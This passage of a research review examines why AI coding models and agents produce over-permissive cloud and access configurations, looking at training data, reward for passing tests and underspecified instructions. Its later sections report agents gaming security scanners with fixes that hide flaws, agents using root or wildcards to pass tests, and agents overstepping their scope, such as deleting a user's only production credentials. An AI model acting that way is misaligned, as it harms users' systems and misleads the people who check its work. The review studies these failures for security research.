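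A language model learns to predict text, and much of its training code comes from public repositories. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, argues that insecure patterns are common there and that models therefore tend to write code that works but is insecure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that models trained on similar data should make similar mistakes. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would explain the similar errors, but so would the difficulty of writing safe C.

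If a model copies public code, it copies what usually follows a request like the one it received, rather than the average of all public code. A permissive pattern can therefore be rare overall and still be the usual answer to one kind of request. Suppose 60% of public examples of a simple storage bucket leave out a protective line. A model that reproduces examples in proportion would omit the line 60% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely answer would omit it every time, which is worse than the code it learned from. If only 40% of the examples left the line out, the second model would always include it and do better than that code.

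Permissive settings could become the norm because tutorial authors want short examples and protections add length. In the Python examples collected for *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), safe snippets averaged 31 tokens and unsafe ones 24, because safe code often includes checks such as certificate validation. Public repositories also keep old settings. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that a tight policy becomes too broad if the cloud provider later splits a permission into finer ones and nobody updates the file.

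### What people publish

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured how much excess access people grant in public code. In October 2025 they collected GitHub projects with at least ten stars and analysed 789 applications built from small functions on Amazon's cloud. Of these, 376 (47.7%) granted permissions the code did not need. The median application granted nine permissions and needed one. The averages are much higher (683 granted and 2.4 needed) because a single wildcard can grant thousands of permissions. The medians are the safer figures because the paper's introduction gives different averages (419 and 1.55).

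The 47.7% could be too high or too low. The tool can't detect calls that pass through some third-party libraries, so it may count a needed permission as excess. But it also restores some of the developer's permissions in case the code analysis missed a use for them. That may be why about 75 of the 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions count as having no excess, although few applications need every action that a wildcard covers.

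Marin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories*, used Trivy to scan 125,936 infrastructure templates from GitHub and from Amazon's public collection of serverless applications. The most frequent problem, about 19% of all those found, was allowing a service to call a function without naming the source that the call may come from. For example, a template that allows Amazon's storage service to call a function should name the bucket. Another 13% or so came from using Amazon's standard encryption key instead of a key that the customer manages, a choice that gives nobody extra access.

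*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* also examined Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers searched posts about Ansible and Puppet, two tools that set up machines from text files, for words such as "password" and "admin". They checked the 2,569 matching posts by hand and found 169 insecure snippets. The main problem was a password or other secret written into the file, which occurred in 108 of the 169. Because the researchers chose search words that suggest a problem, these counts don't show how common insecure snippets are on the site.

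The table lists the settings that affect access in these collections. The last column can't be compared across collections because the researchers counted different things.

| Public source | Setting | Left out or written in | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 789 serverless applications | Wildcard in the actions | Written in | 184 applications (23.3%) |
| The same | Wildcard in the resources | Written in | 630 applications (79.8%) |
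| 125,936 templates | No source named for calls to a function | Left out | About 19% of problems |
| The same | Pages on any website may call the application | Written in | 8 cases |
| 1,374 components on Docker Hub, a public container library | Instructions start the container with full access to its host | Written in | 2 cases |
| 169 insecure Stack Overflow snippets | Administrator rights by default | Written in | 19 snippets |
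| The same | Service listens on every network interface | Written in | 5 snippets |

The templates contain at least eight open cross-origin rules, which let pages on any website call an application. Marin and colleagues found these eight by reading templates themselves, and Trivy had missed them. Broad access looks much more common in some collections than in others. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found administrator rights by default in 84.5% of Terraform repositories. That figure counts repositories, so one broad policy may have been enough for a large project to be included.

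People's habits therefore differ by setting. Most of the applications have a wildcard in the resource field, where a policy requires a value and `*` is the easiest one to write. Very few of the container instructions give the container full access to the host. If models copy public code, they should write many resource wildcards and few fully privileged containers.

Explicit permissive settings are also better evidence of copying than omissions, because an unusual permissive line, unlike a missing one, can be traced to public code.

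### Are models looser than people?

Models look more permissive than humans when judged by scanner findings, which occurred at 3.2 to 3.9 times the human rate in Shaw's comparison. The ratios were so close across six vendors that Shaw suspects a shared cause, probably the public code that all the models learned from. Flood offers a similar but untested explanation for IOActive's results.

But Shaw's human-written files also came from public repositories. A model that wrote like those repositories would have about the same number of findings, yet the models had more than three times as many. The models may have learned from worse code, such as short tutorials. They may also exaggerate common omissions, as in the example of the 60 buckets, or something other than copying may add to the count. Shaw's results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

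The similar ratios are also weaker evidence than they seem, because more than half of the scenarios included a request for an insecure state. Without those scenarios, the ratios range from 2.4 to 3.9 under Shaw's classification and from 2.5 to 4.2 under the independent auditor's. Part of the similarity between vendors therefore came from models following the same instructions.

Shaw's standard tests used a low temperature, which makes a model choose the most likely words most of the time and would have encouraged exaggeration. Claude did slightly better with extended thinking, but Anthropic's interface requires a higher temperature for that mode, so more varied wording may account for some of the gain.

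For access policies, however, the limited evidence suggests that models are less permissive than public code. In Filieri and colleagues' tests on small applications, Claude Opus 4.6 granted about 1.45 times as many actions as the application needed, while the median public application in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study granted nine actions and needed one. The two sets of applications are too different for an exact comparison. But on the one live chatbot where Claude and the developers had both written policies for the same components, Claude granted fewer actions in total.

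Claude's handling of resources is even harder to explain as copying from repositories. Nearly 80% of the public applications use a wildcard for resources, but Claude, when given no advice, often wrote a specific name or a placeholder. Placeholders are common in documentation, so Claude may have been following that instead.

The idea that models copy the most common version also doesn't predict the large gains that Vargas and colleagues got by naming protections in the prompt, unless models have learned separate habits for requests that mention security.

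### When the platform's default changes

As with Supabase's tables, the effect of copying code that leaves out a security setting on Amazon's cloud depends on the date. Before April 2023, a new bucket was private, but a later policy or a setting on an individual file could open it to the public. A model that copied a short bucket configuration file from a 2021 tutorial in 2022 would therefore have left out a useful protection. Amazon has blocked public access by default since April 2023, so the same file now produces a bucket with that protection on.

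The change had the opposite effect on tutorials that open a bucket on purpose, for example to host a public website. An old tutorial could do this with one line that made the files readable by everyone. On a new bucket, that line causes an error unless the author turns the block off first, so newer tutorials need an extra permissive line. If a model copies the extra line into a file for a private bucket, it removes a protection that the bucket would have had by default.

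Comparisons between models and people have to allow for such changes, because many public templates date from before April 2023.

Vendors sometimes loosen access too. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that in December 2021, Amazon mistakenly added permission to read stored files when it updated a ready-made policy used by its support service. The policy was supposed to allow access only to information about the files, such as their names. The change broadened customers' access settings without anyone editing a configuration file.

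### Signs of old text in new answers

Some generated files contain outdated syntax, which suggests that the model learned it from older files. Sonar's *AI is writing more of your Terraform* gives an example in which a model sets a bucket's access inside the block that creates the bucket. Newer versions of Terraform's Amazon plug-in use a separate block. But the outdated line is `acl = "private"`, so the habit the model repeated was restrictive. Sonar sells a code scanner and doesn't say how often models write such lines.

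Passwords could be stronger evidence than firewall rules, which can take only a few forms. A password can be almost anything, so the same one in a tutorial and in a model's answer would be hard to explain without copying. For *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for Terraform files to create a Windows machine on Microsoft's cloud. Both put a password directly in the file, though Claude added a reminder to change it. When asked for random passwords, ChatGPT wrote some that only looked random. Both models also wrote password generators that used Python's `random` module, whose output an attacker can predict, instead of its `secrets` module.

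Trail of Bits did not search tutorials for the same passwords, so its examples show a bad habit but not its source. The examples also come from older models and only a handful of requests. Anyone could repeat the test with current models and search public code for each password they return.

Another explanation is that models have seen too little Terraform. Citing a 2026 study called TerraFormer, Sonar reports that Terraform's language is rarer in training data than the formats other infrastructure tools use. Sonar also cites results in which GPT-4 scored 19.4% on Terraform tasks and 86.6% on Python tasks. Scarcity could well explain why models write files that don't work, but not why their mistakes would open access, since a model that knows little Terraform could just as easily write a rule that is too narrow.

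A fair test of the scarcity explanation would compare how permissive the same model's configurations are in common and rare formats. Shaw collected files in four formats but warns against comparing them, because the program that counted resources missed many in two of them, which inflated those formats' findings per resource.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* makes a more direct comparison between the accepted answers to Stack Overflow questions and the code that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote for the same questions. On an automatic measure of shared wording, each model's code was about 41% similar to the accepted answer, while the two models' code was 72.5% similar to each other's. The models were therefore not simply returning the accepted answer, but they may have been producing a typical answer learned from thousands of posts, which need not resemble any one of them.

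To interpret the 41%, we would also need to know how similar two people's answers to the same question are. If that figure is also about 41%, the models' answers resemble the accepted answer as much as another programmer's would. The measure compares wording rather than settings, so two files could score as nearly identical even if one opens a port to everyone and the other opens it only to one office.

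### What happens when the training data change

The best evidence that training data cause faults in models' code comes from Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They used Semgrep, a static scanner, to check 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a large public collection of code. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions for problems ranging from security flaws to untidy code. The researchers then trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, on all the functions, and another on a set without the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions.

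Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. Both copies wrote working code about equally well, solving 51% and 50% of the problems in a separate test. In response to one prompt for a function that turns a vehicle listing's number into a hash (a short code computed from the number), the first copy used MD5, an outdated method, and the second used the stronger SHA-256.

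Security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760 (calculated from the paper's totals and percentages), while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. The remaining security problems may come from the model's earlier training on about two trillion tokens, which Improta and colleagues could not inspect or clean. They used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to score the results, so the experiment also can't show what happened to faults that Semgrep doesn't detect.

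Some faults did not come from the training examples. The model trained on all the functions often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote conditional statements that did the same thing whether the condition was true or false. Improta and colleagues found these mistakes much less often in the training code. Copying explains much of the difference between the two models, but a model can also frequently make mistakes that are rare in its training data.

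Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a smaller experiment of the same kind. They trained one model on 113,811 functions and another on the same set with 6,965 flagged functions removed, then tested both on five requests. Most of the answers from both models were too broken to judge, which left only one usable comparison, and that is very weak evidence. Asked to look up a user in a database, the model trained on all the functions inserted the username directly into the query, which lets an attacker change what the query does. The other model used safe placeholders, but repeated the same conditions so many times that the query needed repair.

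*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* tested the opposite change by training small models on a few hundred code examples, a small share of which had been replaced with insecure versions. Some of the replacements involved certificate checks and administrator rights, so this experiment is the closest of the three to configurations. Models trained only on safe examples wrote no insecure code in the test. With the replacements, up to about a third of the answers to this group of problems were insecure. Small models can therefore learn permissive settings from a few examples, at least when the request resembles those examples and they come late in training. These conditions favour copying much more than a large model's mixed training data does.

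All three experiments used Python code rather than Terraform files, firewall rules or access policies. The link between public configurations and models' permissive defaults is therefore an inference from a related kind of code.

Filtering would also be harder for configurations. Improta and colleagues could remove every flagged function and keep about 94% of their data. Resource wildcards appear in almost 80% of the public applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied, so removing those applications would discard most of the examples. The model might then write fewer wildcards simply because it had seen fewer policies.

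A better experiment would edit the files instead of deleting them. Researchers could choose several dozen settings, such as firewall address ranges, container users and resource wildcards, and randomly pick half of them. They would replace the permissive version of each picked setting in the training files with a stricter one that still works, and leave the other settings alone. They would then train one model on the edited files and an otherwise identical model on the originals, and give both ordinary requests that don't mention security. If models learn their defaults by copying, the first model should be stricter than the second on the edited settings and differ little on the rest.

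The researchers could also vary how many files they edit. If a model's permissive answers fall steadily as the share of permissive examples falls, the model is reproducing each kind of example about as often as it appears in the data. If they drop suddenly once strict examples become the majority, the model is producing the most common version, which would explain how it could be more permissive than its sources. Each test should count settings the model omits separately from those it writes out, and should run the finished system so that a policy that breaks the application isn't counted as strict.

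The edits would need to apply from the start of the model's training. Changing only a final round would show that a model can learn a new default, but not where the old one came from. Training a large model twice is expensive, so a first experiment would probably use a small one.

Without any new training, researchers could take a model whose training data are public and compare how often each permissive setting appears in the data with how often the model writes it. A close match across many settings would be evidence that the model copies its training data, though people and models might also omit the same line because the platform makes it optional. Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer, could help separate these explanations. If a model opens a login port to the whole internet, for example, researchers could use data attribution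 to test whether old tutorials with the same rule made that answer more likely.

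## Does rewarding task success favour permissive settings?

Reinforcement learning could make a model permissive even if all the public code it had learned from used restrictive settings. If training rewards a model whenever its program works, the model loses the reward for granting too little access but not for granting too much. This argument is valid, but its premises often fail, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on access settings. Some heavily trained models are also among the least over-privileged.

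### The argument in numbers

Suppose a task needs five permissions, and a model that lists them one by one includes each correctly with probability 0.9. If the mistakes are independent, the policy contains all five with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59. A functional test checks only whether the program does its job, so it passes about 59% of these narrow policies and every policy with a wildcard covering all five permissions.

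Now suppose the model makes a group of attempts, half with narrow policies and half with wildcards. Each attempt earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Narrow policies average 0.59 and wildcards average 1, so the mean reward is 0.795. Wildcards therefore score 0.205 above the mean, and narrow policies fall the same amount below it on average. If training makes attempts that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely, the model learns to write more wildcards, although nobody set out to reward broad access.

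A penalty on wildcards reverses the preference only if it is larger than 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, a wildcard still earns 0.7, more than the narrow policy's average of 0.59. The penalty needed depends on how hard the narrow policy is to get right.

| Permissions needed | Chance of including each one | Narrow policies that pass | Penalty needed to favour narrow policies |
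|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 59% | more than 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 35% | more than 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 90% | more than 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 95% | more than 0.05 |

The third row also describes an agent that can correct its errors. Suppose it includes each permission with probability 0.9, then reads the error message and adds a missing one with probability 0.8. Each permission ends up in the policy with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the wildcard loses most of its advantage. More capable models should therefore gain less from wildcards. But if policies with and without wildcards always pass, a functional test can't distinguish between them, so it would not remove a wildcard habit the model already had.

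The argument applies only to settings that can make a test fail. A firewall rule can block the test's own address, certificate verification can reject a test server's self-signed certificate, and row-level security without a policy hides every row. In each case, the open setting makes the test more likely to pass. Traffic logs and backups are different, because a test normally passes with or without them. Rewarding models for passing tests can't easily explain why they leave these out, and these omissions account for many of the scanner findings on model-written Terraform.

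### Checks that don't notice a missing permission

The calculation assumes that a missing permission makes the test fail, but many checks on infrastructure code can't detect one. Terraform's validity check reads a file without running anything, so it accepts a policy with three of the five permissions. Deployment can also succeed with permissions missing, because Amazon's cloud will usually create a function and its access role without checking that the role covers everything the function does. The error appears only when the function runs.

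In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write templates for Amazon's cloud from 153 descriptions, tried to deploy each template in a test account, and returned any error to the model. On average, the models produced a deployable template for 24.6% of the descriptions on the first attempt and 74.8% by the fifteenth. The researchers then scanned the deployed templates with Checkov. Of those with at least one applicable rule, only 8.4% passed all the rules that applied.

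Zhang and colleagues measured security only after the last round, so their results don't show that the models made their templates less secure in order to make them deployable. The share that passed might have been just as low at the start. The pass mark is also strict. The templates satisfied 75.3% of the individual rules they faced, but if nine independent rules applied to a template and it had that chance of satisfying each, it would pass all nine only about 8% of the time.

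The results for individual models don't suggest a trade-off either. GPT-4o had both the lowest deployment rate (55.2%) and the lowest share of fully compliant templates (6.1%). Claude 3.7 did much better on deployment (92.8%) and somewhat better on compliance (10.4%).

The feedback also rarely concerned access. The five most common errors, almost 30% of the total, involved missing or nonexistent parameter values, invented properties, a needless function and extra spaces. None of the five was a refused permission that a wildcard would have fixed. The models also received the errors in their prompts, with no further training, so the experiment tests how they use feedback, not what they learn from reward.

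### What open test environments allow

Permissions matter more when an agent works on a live machine, but benchmarks often give it more access than an employer would. Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, normally lets agents change the test machine freely. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, reran its 89 tasks with tighter settings, using a tool they call Boundary-Bench. They tested twelve models, each in a coding application, three times per task at each of three levels:

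- **Open:** the agent runs as root, with unrestricted internet access and a writable file system.
- **No root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
- **Strict:** the agent also has access to only a fixed list of websites and can write to only a few folders.

The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents discovered them only when an action failed. Across all 89 tasks, the strict level lowered success rates by 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) to 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Some of that loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the strict level forbade. The table gives the results for the other 82.

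| Outcome | Open | No root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root access accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The loss also fell mainly on tasks whose reference solutions had relied on the permissive settings. Only 50 of the benchmark's 89 reference solutions still worked at the strict level. Davidovich and colleagues had to write new solutions for another 32 tasks, and the agents' success fell by 15.8 points on those, compared with 2.0 points on the 50 tasks whose original solutions still worked.

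A test can even require privilege that the task doesn't need. The researchers found five tests that required an incidental detail, such as installing a program in a particular place. At the strict level, an agent couldn't write to that place, so it built the program in a folder it was allowed to use and failed the test. After the researchers corrected the tests, the success rate rose from 0% to 80.6% on one task, rose on another, and stayed the same on the other three. If such a test were used as a training reward, only an agent that wrote to a system folder would be rewarded.

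Even a well-designed test would give an agent no reason to avoid root in an open environment. Avoiding it may also take longer, since successful runs at the strict level used 26% more tokens than matching runs at the open level. If training limits an agent's time, using root could earn more reward because the agent would finish more often.

The experiment tested finished models, so it can't show what they learned from open environments in training. Restrictions slow people down too. The agents also had some skill at working without the lost access. On two tasks the researchers examined closely, 97% of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it the usual way.

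Developers don't always reward a submission just for passing its tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software tasks in which the developers tested each submission in a separate environment, so an agent couldn't pass by altering its own machine. A second model examined the submissions that passed, and any it judged to have cheated earned zero reward. These precautions would be less effective against a permissive setting in the submitted code, because the setting goes into the test environment with the rest of the code. A judge looking for cheating may also accept a needless wildcard, because the program does work.

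### When the scanner becomes the target

Developers could instead add a security scan to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, gives a weight of 0.6 to whether the code works and 0.4 to the scan result. If the scanner scored a wildcard 0 and a narrow policy 1 in the five-permission example, the wildcard would earn 0.6 and the narrow policy would average 0.6 × 0.59 + 0.4 ≈ 0.75, so training would favour the narrow policy.

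This works only if the scanner detects the wildcard. In the pilot's evaluation, the scanner found nothing wrong with any program, so every answer received the full 0.4 for security. If the same happened with access policies, the wildcard would score 1.0 and the narrow policy would still average 0.75, so the reward would favour wildcards despite including a security score.

A model can also satisfy a scanner without making a sound repair. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on repairing 70 faulty configuration files. In one case, Checkov flagged an unencrypted disk, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the machine's public address instead, which restricted access but left the disk unencrypted. The model added encryption after seeing the result of a new scan. With this kind of feedback, 68% to 92% of repairs passed, depending on the model, compared with 32% to 50% without it.

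However, the same scanner provided the feedback and judged the result. A repair passed if the file was readable, the original finding had gone and no new kind of finding had appeared. Nothing checked that the system still worked, so a model could pass by deleting the disk. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses the same problem in training. Because an empty program has no vulnerabilities, the paper's reward also depends on whether the answer keeps roughly the length and structure of working code. A functional test has the opposite weakness, since it can reward a model for granting access that nobody needs.

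*TerraProbe* tested repairs by three older models. Reviewers examined 14 repairs of real projects by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and classed ten as "deceptive fixes", which removed the scanner's finding but left the danger in place. In nine of the ten, according to the paper, the model had rearranged an access policy so that Checkov no longer detected a resource wildcard. The paper reports that these repairs passed all five of its automated checks.

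The wildcard result is too doubtful to count as evidence that models learn to hide excess access from scanners. All nine cases involve rule CKV2_AWS_11, which the paper describes as a test for wildcards, but Checkov's own list gives that number to a rule about traffic logs on virtual networks, not access policies. The paper also reports that nine of the ten deceptive fixes caused new Checkov findings, so they can't all have passed the paper's check for a completely clean scan. When the researchers supplied missing parts of the test setup so that more repairs could be compared, reviewers found no deceptive fixes among 31 cases.

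*TerraProbe* cites an earlier study that supports a weaker point. In that study, GPT-4 removed 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of the apparent successes were invalid or didn't fix the real problem. A reward based only on removing alarms would have counted those as successes too.

### What repeated revision does

Pressure to make things work can also arise within a single session, when an agent keeps revising a file until the errors stop. If the agent responds by loosening settings, the file should become less secure with each revision.

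The security pass rate of Terraform code mostly rises as models revise it, at least when the feedback includes security. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 sequences of up to five revisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. After each round, the models received errors from Terraform's validity check and Checkov's security checks. The pass rate on the security checks rose from 73% to 83.4% in the fourth round, then slipped to 82.6% in the fifth.

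Some revisions did undo earlier protections, but it is hard to say how many. In 13.8% of the sequences, a rule that had passed in one round failed in the next. This count is too high because one rule can apply to several resources. If one storage bucket passes a rule and another fails it, both before and after a revision, the method records a failure even though nothing has changed. Agyekum and Santos also did a stricter count, which included only rules that went from passing on every resource to failing on every resource, and got 3.3%. That count misses real losses, such as a revision that leaves one of two encrypted buckets unencrypted. The true rate is probably between the two. About 37% of the failures in the broader count disappeared in a later round.

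Studies of ordinary programs found worse results. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), a model revised programs ten times, and vulnerabilities accumulated even when the prompts asked it to improve security. Agyekum and Santos put the increase at 37.6% after five rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o, many of which ended with more vulnerabilities. Among the sequences with explicit instructions to strengthen security, 28.6% got worse, sometimes because the model removed code that checked the program's input.

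Adding a scanner doesn't necessarily help. Agyekum and Santos cite GPT-4o experiments, apparently the same ones, in which using a scanner to accept or reject revisions raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%. The model could presumably remove a protection the scanner didn't check while fixing something it did.

The Terraform and program results conflict less than they appear to. The Terraform study measured the share of checks that passed, while the program studies counted vulnerabilities, which tend to increase as a program grows. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* found more vulnerabilities in more complex programs. The Terraform study also instructed its models to follow least privilege, so its results provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when its only goal is to clear an error.

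None of these studies measured whether revisions granted more access. The closest evidence is Deng and colleagues' audit of deployed applications, where agents had introduced some of the flaws by weakening a protection to clear an error. But these agents were already trained, and their models could have learned to do this from people who fix errors the same way.

### Trained models that choose less privilege

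Rewarding task success doesn't always make models permissive. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily for coding and tool use, yet in Yang and colleagues' tests of tool choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were among the least over-privileged models. The much smaller Qwen3-8B was the most over-privileged.

This doesn't rule out that rewarding task success pushes models toward permissive settings. The models differ in size, data and safety training, and safety training could outweigh the effect of rewarding success. More capable models may also need permissive settings less, because they can more often complete the task with narrow ones. In Jha and colleagues' mostly small samples, however, OpenAI's newer models weakened connection security more often than its older ones.

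Claude's access policies are harder to reconcile with the reward argument, because Claude did not default to broad ones. In Filieri and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote policies too specific to run, and most of them worked only after the researchers suggested wildcards. If Claude had practised on many similar tasks and been rewarded only when the application ran, it should have learned to use wildcards without the suggestion. Perhaps its training rarely involved running access policies on a live system, or perhaps other training discouraged wildcards.

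Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training would remove some of the differences between models. No such comparison seems to have been published for access settings. The nearest examples concern flaws in ordinary code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with and without a stage of fine-tuning on examples of security fixes and a stage of reinforcement learning. The model wrote more vulnerable code with reinforcement learning alone than with both stages. With fine-tuning alone, it was worse than with both at writing code that was correct and secure.

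Those results don't show what happens when reward depends only on whether the program works, because the training was meant to make code more secure. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* comes closer to isolating the effect of reward, since it removes parts of the reward one at a time, but it too measures vulnerabilities rather than permissions.

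No study cited here isolates reward as the cause of permissive settings. To do that, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with a live system that refuses any action the policy doesn't allow. One copy would earn reward whenever the application worked, and another only if the policy also contained no unnecessary permissions. A third copy, trained without enforcement, would show how much of the effect depends on missing permissions causing failures. If the reward argument is right, the first copy should grant more access than it did before training, while settings that can't make a test fail, such as traffic logs, should change little.

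## How much comes from not knowing the user's situation?

Missing information probably accounts for some permissive settings. It explains why a model has to guess, but it doesn't explain as well why the guess is permissive. In experiments, agents overstepped less when the instruction named the exact target or stated what was off limits. Telling them the work was on a production system changed almost nothing, and labeling which tools were powerful mostly delayed their use.

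Suppose a developer asks for a server with remote login but doesn't specify which address they will connect from, who else needs access, what data the server will hold, or whether it is a short-lived demo. A rule that admits every IPv4 address (0.0.0.0/0) works in all of these cases, while a rule for one office works only if the model guesses the office's address. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a file upload service that doesn't specify whether the public, a company's staff or a few trusted users will reach it.

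Missing information about the user's situation can explain a permissive setting only when the restrictive value depends on a fact the model lacks, such as an address range, a bucket's name or the rule for who owns a row. It doesn't explain running a container as root, because a Dockerfile can specify a non-root user wherever the container will run. It also doesn't explain `verify=False`, unless the model expects a test server with a self-signed certificate.

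Ma and colleagues found vulnerabilities in more than 56% of every model's answers to prompts with gaps or risky requests. When they filled in the missing details about where the code would run, they also added security constraints, so their experiment can't show the effect of the details alone. Three other experiments separate the two effects better.

### Instructions that don't name the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same environment and correct action. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target, and whether they place the work on a contained development system or a shared production one. The agents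 could act without approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed anything it should have left alone.

| Agent program and model | Did only what was intended | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
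| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

These are shares of all runs. The overstepping rates in the paper's abstract are higher, 55.8% to 67.8%, because they are shares of only the runs in which the agent acted.

Naming the target made the most difference. When the instruction named the exact target, agents exceeded the intended scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects, the rate was 87.0%. Much of that increase comes from agents picking the wrong object, because changing somebody else's resource counts as exceeding the scope. Vague wording about the action mattered less, raising the rate from 47.3% to 66.3%.

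The production wording had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of the development versions and 64.0% of the production versions, and went beyond the scope about equally often (54.9% and 54.3%). Models usually don't know whether a system is live, and this experiment supplied that fact more directly than any other. If not knowing it were a main reason for overstepping, the production wording should have made the agents more careful. However, a few words in a prompt may be too weak a cue, and four of the five setups used small, cheap models.

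Models also responded differently to incomplete instructions. When run in the same program, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask.

Most of these tasks have little to do with access, and deleting the wrong branch doesn't make anything more permissive. But agents exceeded the scope most often on shared systems, such as traffic routing (59.8%) and infrastructure capacity (77.2%), where one change affects more than the named target. Changing a firewall rule or a shared access policy also has these wider effects.

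### Saying what is off limits

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user wants a folder tidied that contains two junk files and the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted everything in it.

The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

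The effect was much smaller in a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the possible mistakes. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios without stated limits and 11.8% of those with them. For MiniMax-M2.7 the figures were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 170 scenarios, so the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points. The results from the smaller set were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax test on scenarios without stated limits, the rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6%.

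Telling an agent what is allowed is closer to giving it a rule than to describing the user's situation. The experiment therefore suggests that agents mostly keep to the limits they are given, but it doesn't show whether they would work out the same limits from a description of the network or the data.

The program around the model mattered more than the statement. On the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, another agent program, although the tasks contained the same information. Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues, but they had turned off its confirmation setting for the test, so the cause is uncertain. Agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks, so they didn't avoid overstepping by doing less work.

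### Labels that show a tool's power

A model may also lack information about the permissions themselves. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the 544 ToolPrivBench tasks on eight models. In these tasks, ordinary tools fail once and then work. Some runs added a privilege label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". Others added an instruction to prefer least privilege, both the label and the instruction, or a neutral label giving the tool's response time.

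In the table, "early escalation" is ToolPrivBench's measure and means that the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one. "Safely completed" means that the agent finished the task without using any high-privilege tool.

| Model | Early escalation, no label | Early escalation, label | Safely completed, no label | Safely completed, label | Safely completed, instruction | Safely completed, both |
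|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
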